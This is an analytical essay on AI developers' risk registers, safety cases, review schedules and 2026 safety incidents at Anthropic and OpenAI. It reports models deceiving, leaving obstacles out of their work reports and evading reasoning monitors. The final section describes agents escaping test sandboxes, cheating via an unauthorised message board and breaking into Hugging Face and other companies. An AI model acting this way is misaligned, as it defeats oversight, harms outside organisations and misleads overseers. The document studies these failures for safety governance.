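- **Transfer.** It buys insurance. The chance of an attack stays at 0.2%, but an insurer pays part of the bill.
- **Accept.** A senior person signs off on 0.2%, which in this case means overriding the company's own tolerance.

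Transferring risk, such as through insurance, helps least with tail risks. Money cannot undo mass deaths, and a policy that pays out up to $500 million would cover 0.05% of the losses from a disaster that caused $1 trillion in damage.

The two engineers in the entry's action plan could finish retraining the filter on time and still produce one that blocks only 91% of harmful requests. The developer should therefore count the action as complete only when the filter blocks at least 95% in a test, and should keep the residual rating at 0.2% until then.

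Somebody should also sign for the remaining risk, because otherwise the company accepts it by default when it continues to sell the model.

### How good a safeguard has to be

For SaferAI's register, Campos and colleagues require a minimum level of a key control indicator at each level of a key risk indicator. If blocking a given share of harmful requests removes the same share of the risk, a filter must block at least 1 − (tolerance ÷ inherent risk) of those requests to keep the risk within tolerance. The table applies this formula to the grid example, with invented figures and the same tolerance of 0.1% a year.

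| Model's score on the attack test | Inherent risk per year | Share of harmful requests the filter must block |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0.1% | None |
| 20% to 40% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 40% to 70% | 2% | 95% |
| Above 70% | 10% | 99% |

The current model scores 44%, so it needs a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests. If the next model scores 75%, the inherent risk is five times higher, and the filter has to block 99%. The developer has to finish the better filter before it deploys the new model, regardless of the date in the plan. Tying the deadline to the model's abilities is useful because abilities can improve faster than a yearly plan allows for.

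The rule depends on the accuracy of the control indicator, and a developer may measure its filter only where the filter runs. Suppose the filter blocks 99% of harmful requests there, but 5% of all harmful requests arrive through a channel with no filter. The weekly test would still show 99%, but the developer would block only about 94% overall (0.95 × 0.99), and almost six times as many harmful requests would get through as the rule allows.

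### Anthropic's dated goals

The closest published equivalent to a treatment plan is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. These were its goals as of 5 May 2026.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Publish proposals for managing AI risks across the industry |
| "Moonshot R&D" projects | 15 and 30 September 2026 | Explore unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers |
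| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Systematically check training data and Claude's behaviour against its published principles |
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Find ways round its own safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward scheme do together |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Investigate misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some products |
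| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats |
| General security | 1 July 2027 | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements |

Anthropic's goals all have dates, but none has a named owner. Anthropic says many of them need coordination across departments and reporting lines, which is when a named owner helps most. The goals also vary in how easy they are to check. The red-teaming goal is the easiest, because Anthropic can compare its own team's results with those of the outsiders.

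Anthropic reported in April that it had met two earlier goals: launching the moonshot projects and writing an internal report on how new rules for storing data could improve its safeguards. Both were sensible first steps, but neither reduced a risk by itself.

Anthropic had promised that within six weeks of the data report it would either set a new public goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not. It had started a major project on data storage and thought other internal processes would keep the work moving. They may well do so, but outsiders no longer have a date by which to check progress.

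On the same day, Anthropic postponed the first phase of one moonshot project from 15 May to 30 September so that the staff could work on general security, where it expected a larger benefit. It had also come to doubt that the isolated computer networks the project was exploring would be feasible within one or two years. A good plan allows changes like this, and Anthropic explained this one publicly.

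The company describes the roadmap's contents as public goals and "not hard commitments". It will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't meet them, and the Responsible Scaling Policy requires its risk reports to cover any goals it misses. This puts some pressure on the company to meet its goals, but missing one doesn't oblige it to stop anything.

The general security goal may also come too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but it does not list general security among them, and the target date for that goal is July 2027. If the models reached that point in February, the security work could be finished five months after the risk it is meant to reduce arises. The roadmap also gives no estimate of how much each goal would lower any of the ratings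 in the risk reports.

### What the third version of Anthropic's policy changed about pausing

A treatment plan needs a rule for what happens when the safeguards aren't ready. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that rule with narrower commitments.

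Under the July edition, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
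- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if several developers are close together and some of them are careless, or if a model is dangerous only because it is good at designing biological weapons. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and its policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. But SaferAI's rule would require a developer in the same position to pause.

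Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. Suppose two developers each attract half of all would-be attackers, and the careful developer's filters stop 99% of its attackers while the other's stop 90%. Overall, 5.5% get through. If the careful developer withdraws its model and all its attackers move to the other one, 10% get through.

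This argument is stronger for misuse by customers than for accidents inside the company. Attackers can switch to a rival's model, but if Anthropic pauses an internal system that might sabotage its research, that risk goes away. A rival might have a similar accident, but Anthropic's pause wouldn't make it more likely. A commitment to pause risky internal work would therefore slow Anthropic somewhat without sending attackers elsewhere.

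Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, both the board and the trust have to approve the risk report.

### OpenAI's rule for accepting risk

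OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework bars the company from deploying a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. In both cases, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves a lot to judgement.

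OpenAI is clearer about who makes that judgement. Its staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads both, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The safeguards report is the kind of evidence a treatment plan needs to show that actions have been completed. But the Frontier Governance Framework does not give dates for particular improvements or an owner for each action.

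OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A register may list a filter and a monitor as safeguards, but a safety case must include the reasons the two together are enough and the evidence for each step of that reasoning.

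In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because models gain unexpected properties at each new level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

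By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. After deployment, it relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

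OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The stopping time is a good control indicator because staff can measure it in a drill, but it covers only the time after the order. If monitoring took two hours to notice a problem, the model would have run for two hours and 35 seconds.

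Outsiders will test some of these safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The results would be much better evidence of whether the safeguards work than a statement that they exist, because the evaluators can look for failures that OpenAI did not expect.

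### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the cancellation to the model's poor scores on alignment tests. The model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

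This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes refuse to accept a residual risk even when refusing is expensive. It is weaker evidence of where the limit is, because without a published figure for acceptable risk, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed the standard narrowly or by a long way.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. His objection applies to risk acceptance in general. The people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no part in the decision, and a company with less money or a closer competitor might have decided differently given the same test results.

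OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, it behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

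In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz argues that similar test scores from one model to the next mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. Even if the tests stayed equally reliable, similar scores would not mean similar risk. If a model misbehaves as often as the last one but can do twice as much damage each time, the residual risk doubles. GPT-6.2 Astra may be able to do more damage than earlier models, because it is the first OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

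Holding a model back also leaves some risk, because staff may still use it and somebody could steal it. Anthropic, which has delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety, told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks, as Exame reported.

### Eleven months without the filters

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible." That rating depended heavily on the filters on its most capable models. In its August report, the company disclosed that these filters had not been running for one large group of people.

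The group was made up of contractors who help train Anthropic's models by talking to them and rating their answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any conversations on the contractors' platforms. The Next Web reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

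Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer, who tries to get dangerous answers out of a model.

Giving even a few people unfiltered access can add substantial risk. If a filter stops 99% of attackers, one unfiltered attacker is as dangerous as 100 filtered ones. If contractors were as likely as other users to be malicious, 50,000 of them without filters would pose about as much risk as five million filtered users. The actual risk from contractors could be higher or lower, depending on how well the vendors screened them and how many attackers knew about the unfiltered access.

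After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had typed during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
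| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest for the red-teamers. A malicious red-teamer would ask much the same questions as an honest one, so their transcripts might look normal. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 30 is consistent with problems in up to about 10% of the group, or 38 transcripts. The conversations were short, which is reassuring if an attacker needs sustained help, as Anthropic assumes, but less so if someone spread a project over many short conversations that each looked harmless.

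An outside review might settle some of these doubts, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for one when Mowshowitz reviewed the August report.

Because of the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating to "low". It had listed the right harm and described real safeguards, but it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a possible source of that harm. Its February claim that it knew of no recent day with a working public jailbreak could be true, but the claim did not cover people who had no filters to bypass.

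A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026 through an outside tip, and Anthropic's own monitoring had not flagged it. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model itself or reached customer data.

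Anthropic writes that finding the filter gap makes it think similar problems are more likely. It also asked Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft of the August report against internal records. Claude pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair. The company says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

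### Safeguards that fail together

The filter gap arose when a setting meant only for internal use switched off the blocking of dangerous conversations. It lasted so long partly because the same setting also switched off the logging that would have sent those conversations for review, so the two nominally separate safeguards were not independent.

Safeguards can fail together because of a shared cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at once one time in 10,000 (1% × 1%). But suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that always disables both. That cause occurs 0.5% of the time, so both fail at once about one time in 200. A register entry calculated as if the failures were independent would understate this risk by a factor of about 50.

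A much smaller overlap also matters.

| Share of failures with a common cause | How often both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |

For tail risks, whether safeguards share a cause of failure can matter more than how good each safeguard is. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail about one time in 10,000. If one failure in 100 has a common cause, that risk roughly doubles. If half of failures do, it rises to about one in 200, and adding a third safeguard that depends on the same cause leaves it there. Adding an independent one that also fails 1% of the time reduces it to about one in 20,000. A treatment plan should therefore record what each safeguard depends on, including software settings, staff, suppliers and test data.

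OpenAI says that if one layer of protection fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert. But a model that recognises tests and hides its reasoning could weaken two layers at once, by looking well behaved in alignment tests and getting past the monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that both abilities are growing. The control room works from the central system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch, but a fault in that system could leave every team without one.

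A developer can look for shared causes by testing safeguards together everywhere people use its models. Every day, it could send a harmless test message that the filter should block through each channel, and raise an alarm if the message gets an answer. It could also compare the number of exchanges its models handle with the number its filters check. The contractors' platforms averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, and the filters checked none of them. A daily comparison would probably have exposed the gap within a day or two, unless the same setting had also switched off the count.

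## Annual reviews and the updates between them

When Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons in February 2026, its filters were not running on the contractors' platforms. It published the corrected rating in August. How long an error like this lasts depends partly on how soon the developer has to review the rating.

A developer can review its framework, its rating of a risk, or its report on a single model, and these reviews follow different timetables. A new method of attack can make a rating wrong while the framework remains sensible. A framework can also set a threshold in the wrong place, even if every model report follows it exactly.

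| Text | Framework | Rating of a risk | Report on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yearly; the developer publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | No public timetable; summaries of internal-use assessments go to the state, normally every three months | With each new or substantially modified model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | The same, but the state office must agree to any other schedule | The same |
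| EU Code of Practice | Every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt the framework or its own compliance | Part of the model report | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; sooner if the case for accepting the risk is materially weaker |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Every 12 months; changes in law, technology or incidents can also prompt a review | Part of the model report | A decision every six months on whether to update; sooner after a serious incident or a material change in the model or its use |
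| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No fixed date | Every three to six months | Separate analysis of a model that is significantly more capable or, if internal, significantly riskier than those already analysed |

Only Anthropic's policy has a public timetable for rating whole risks rather than single models. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic keeps a separate document to comply with California's law, so the yearly review the law requires doesn't directly apply to the policy.

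OpenAI decides every six months whether an update is necessary. Under exceptions taken from the EU Code, it won't consider one necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's rules for comparing models.

The exception for unchanged abilities is risky because the danger can grow while the model stays the same, for example when attackers find a new way around its filters. OpenAI has a separate trigger for such changes, but it works only if somebody notices them. The exception for a planned release depends on the release going ahead as planned. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. If it had skipped an update because it expected that model, the old report would have stayed in place, and the framework doesn't set a new date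 for such cases.

### From draft to changelog

In its yearly assessment of its framework, OpenAI considers changes in the law, model capabilities and available safeguards, as well as incidents elsewhere in the industry. Several senior officials can propose changes. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. If the assessment finds that OpenAI has not complied with the EU Code, the company must also write a plan to correct this.

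Giving lawyers this job makes sense for a document about legal compliance, but they are better able to notice a missing legal requirement than a capability threshold that is too high.

At Anthropic, subject experts draft each risk report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. As well as future risks, the report must cover safeguards that changed or lapsed since the last one, and decisions made between reports to use powerful models internally. The same two officials propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

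The policy's changelog lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them since February 2026. For some versions, Anthropic also publishes a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change in wording. Its web page offered them for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the rewrite that changed the rule on pausing. The omission is understandable, because a redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, but it makes the largest change the hardest to trace.

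Small edits can matter too. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and three days later clarified that some of its remarks concerned only the kinds of misalignment it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. Without the changelog, a reader of the first version would probably not have known that the reassurance had narrowed.

### Published results of a yearly review

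Anthropic published the results of one such review in October 2024, a year after its first policy. Anthropic listed four places where it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements:

- It finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing whether a model could work independently.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts.
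- In one field, it had not designed the tests to show a sixfold safety margin, meaning room for a model to grow that much before it became dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The incomplete tests are the most worrying for a tail risk, much more so than the three-day delay, because they can make a model look less capable than it is.

The remedies are more revealing than the lapses, because three of the four findings led Anthropic to change its rules. After the late tests, it extended the deadline to six months, explaining that the shorter deadline had made its teams favour frequent tests over better ones. It clarified the rule on named tasks, and it replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement because it couldn't measure the margin confidently. Each decision is defensible, but Anthropic mainly changed its practice only for the incomplete tests, where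 it started to track the gaps.

Anthropic wrote that review itself. Its current policy calls for an outside review about once a year to check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its ratings were right. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result. OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing a changelog for material updates but not the assessment behind them, so a review that changes nothing could leave no public record. Readers then couldn't tell a careful review from a missed one. A one-page note with the date, the questions asked and the number of lapses found would solve most of this problem without exposing anything sensitive.

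### The February and August ratings

The table follows Anthropic's four ratings through 2026. The August ratings are those given in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

| Threat | February | Between the reports | August | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment ("sabotage" in February) | "Very low but not negligible" | April: "very low, but higher than for previous models" | "Low" | Recent cybersecurity incidents |
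| Automated research | "Very low" | July: revised threshold | "Low" | Tests too easy for the best models; signs of faster research |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | None | "Low", also applied to February | The filter gap |
| New chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | May: revised threshold | "Low", with substantial uncertainty | No change |

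The blog post reports two increases and says automated research stayed at "low". However, the table in Anthropic's February report rates it "very low", and METR's May review repeats that rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the corrections METR expected, still gives Anthropic's conclusion as "very low". If the August rating is "low", three of the four ratings went up. The confusion may come from a sentence just below the February table, where Anthropic called the risks "low" for all four threats.

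A new model, Mythos Preview, prompted an extra update to the misalignment rating. In April, Anthropic found that the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the steps between earlier releases, so the good record of past models was weaker evidence about the new one. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic didn't think these errors posed a significant danger at the model's level of ability, but considered the same standard of care insufficient for more capable models.

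April's rating is not strictly comparable with the other two. It covered six pathways to harm instead of eight, leaving out sabotage at other AI developers and in governments because few outsiders had access to the model. Anthropic had also stopped counting honest mistakes as part of the threat. Because the scope narrowed, the rise in the rating may understate the increase in risk.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes the August increase mainly to tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran from 25 to 28 July, in which models acted against real targets on the internet. The report didn't strictly have to cover these tests because its coverage ended on 15 July, but the policy allows Anthropic to include later events without promising a complete account of them. Including the tests was clearly right, since they changed the rating.

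The evidence on automated research had weakened while the models had improved. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not yet think it had doubled the speed. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on the CoBench test, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic had also revised the definition of the automated research threshold on 8 July, a week before the report's coverage ended. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only keep AI progress at its usual pace, even if progress would have slowed to half that pace without them. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. This fits a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but half of the company's progress would still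 depend on AI. A reader comparing the February and August ratings needs the changelog to know that the definition changed.

The correction to the known-weapons rating shows a weakness in Anthropic's timetable. The filter gap ended in April, but the public learned about it only in August. Anthropic's policy requires an early update for certain new models, but the discovery that a safeguard wasn't working can generally wait until the next report. The EU Code and OpenAI's framework are better on this point, because a serious incident can require a new model report straight away.

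### How far models can move between reviews

One common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a four-month doubling time, that is 2^(12/4) = 8 in a year and 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 in six months. At that rate, if a model could complete an eight-hour task at one yearly review, its successor could complete a 64-hour task, or eight working days, by the next.

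| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |

The 89-day figure is METR's estimate for the period since 2024, from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and seven months is roughly its trend since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were close to four months. The current rate is very uncertain. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered some recent results by up to 20%, and in May it described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. The strongest models have reached that limit, so this measure can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed.

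Task length is also an imperfect measure of risk. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long may be no better at growing a virus, while a small improvement in hiding its actions could let it defeat a monitor. But even at the slowest growth rate in the table, task length would more than triple between yearly reviews, which is a large change to let pass without re-examining a rating.

Ratings are also somewhat old when they appear. The information in Anthropic's reports may end up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away. By then, a reader could be relying on information that is seven months old. Task length would have grown about 3.4-fold in that time if it doubled every four months. The information in the August report, for example, ends before the release of Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz points out that the report's misalignment chapter covers only existing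 models, and he would like it to project the risk from future ones as well. A projection would help readers judge how soon the rating might become outdated.

### Fixed dates and triggers

Anthropic once tied reassessments to growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. Its October 2024 policy required it to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of other improvements. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. At 81-fold a year, it takes 3.8 months. Reassessments therefore come sooner when progress speeds up, which wouldn't happen if they were set for fixed dates.

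The 2026 policy's triggers depend more on judgement. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research than before, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The time it takes to reach that conclusion doesn't count towards the 30 days.

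Triggers can also miss gradual change. Ten successive models, each 10% better than the last, add up to a 2.6-fold improvement (1.1^10), even if no single step looks significant. If Anthropic analyses each model briefly in a system card, the baseline for comparison resets each time. A full report on a fixed date would show the accumulated change.

Triggers also work only if someone notices the problem, and sometimes nobody does until another company has an accident. Mowshowitz describes one evaluation at Anthropic in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three cases in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records.

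Fixed review dates also have drawbacks. A tight deadline can lead to rushed tests, as Anthropic found with its three-month rule, and a distant one gives people a reason to save bad news for the next report. A scheduled review may also miss a fault if the reviewers reread the old documents without testing the safeguards. Anthropic's February report came out during the filter gap and did not reveal it.

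The best arrangement combines fixed dates with triggers and reviews the register at whichever comes first, as the EU Code does for frameworks. Fixed dates are especially valuable for tail risks, because the first serious incident may be the catastrophe itself. For the same reason, triggers should include near misses and changes in indicators, such as a filter's blocking rate falling below its target.

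Updates between reports can be informative when they give results. In its roadmap log, Anthropic reports completing the internal red-teaming goal it had set for January 2027. It tried eight questions from its reward scheme against three generations of filters, and its internal effort beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. The internal effort took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Readers can see from this how Anthropic measured success, but the result also suggests that a skilled attacker with similar tools might find holes just as quickly.

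### The case for revising often

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made the case for early, imperfect frameworks in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. He argued that developers shouldn't wait for a mature science of measuring these abilities, because the abilities might arrive sooner. Developers could instead adopt rough commitments, learn from trying to follow them, and revise them often. Regulators could later build on whatever had worked.

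Anthropic's record somewhat supports this argument. Its 2024 review uncovered problems that a company without a policy would have had no reason to look for. In April 2026, readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the improvement in AI systems, and Anthropic clarified that it meant the latter. A company that tried to perfect its definitions before publishing would have missed this feedback.

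Making a policy easy to improve also makes it easy to weaken, especially when a strict rule is about to become hard to meet. In version 2.1 of its policy, published in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stronger security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come through jailbreaks than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be true, but the timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if the old requirement had been easy to meet.

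Other revisions have strengthened the rules. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in 2024, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Counting the changes in each direction wouldn't show much about whether the rules are stronger overall, since one weakened rule on theft could outweigh several improvements in reporting.

Mowshowitz wants it to be much harder for developers to change a rule, especially in response to something that is about to happen. He thinks they should sometimes keep to a threshold that now looks foolish, even when that has real downsides. But he still wants developers to be able to relax rules, because otherwise they would avoid writing strict ones.

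A waiting period for looser rules would preserve most of the benefit of frequent revision. A developer could apply stricter rules immediately but looser ones only after 60 days, and never to a model already in final testing. Delaying the April clarification would have done little harm. In May 2025, under this policy, Anthropic would have had to meet its original security standard for Claude Opus 4, delay the release, or say publicly that it was making an exception.

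## How the documents compare with the incidents of 2026

Reviewing a register more often helps only if it covers the things that go wrong. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests. These incidents allow a limited check of the two companies' earlier documents. For each incident, a reader can check whether the developer's most recent document before it listed this kind of event, how it rated the risk, which safeguard the developer relied on, and whether the document changed afterwards.

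### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using sandboxes that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped, took over parts of the company's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

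The agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test. They shared what they found on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant what the team had seen was, and the tests resumed. A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, eight days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

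OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Mowshowitz's account wrongly suggested that this was the number of times a model went online.

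An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. It continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, then used a security company's credentials to get further into that company's systems.
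- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The first search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

| Incident | Latest earlier document | Was it listed? | How was it rated? | Safeguard relied on | What changed afterwards? |
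|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes, under the broad heading of loss of control | No current rating; most tiers exploratory | Sandboxes without internet access | OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework and began a disclosure scheme |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations, from April | Risk Report, February 2026 | Not among the eight pathways | Sabotage: "very low but not negligible" | A partner's test environment, wrongly believed to be offline | August report: broader name for the threat, rating of "low", new sections on tests |
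| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | Pilot report on sabotage, October 2025 | Outside the usual meaning of sabotage | Sabotage: "very low, but not completely negligible" | The same | Nothing in February, because Anthropic had not yet found the incident |

### OpenAI listed the risk but had no settled scale for it

The Hugging Face attack fits OpenAI's definition of loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. It fits the framework's entry on cyberattacks less well, because that entry mainly covers models that help malicious people, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

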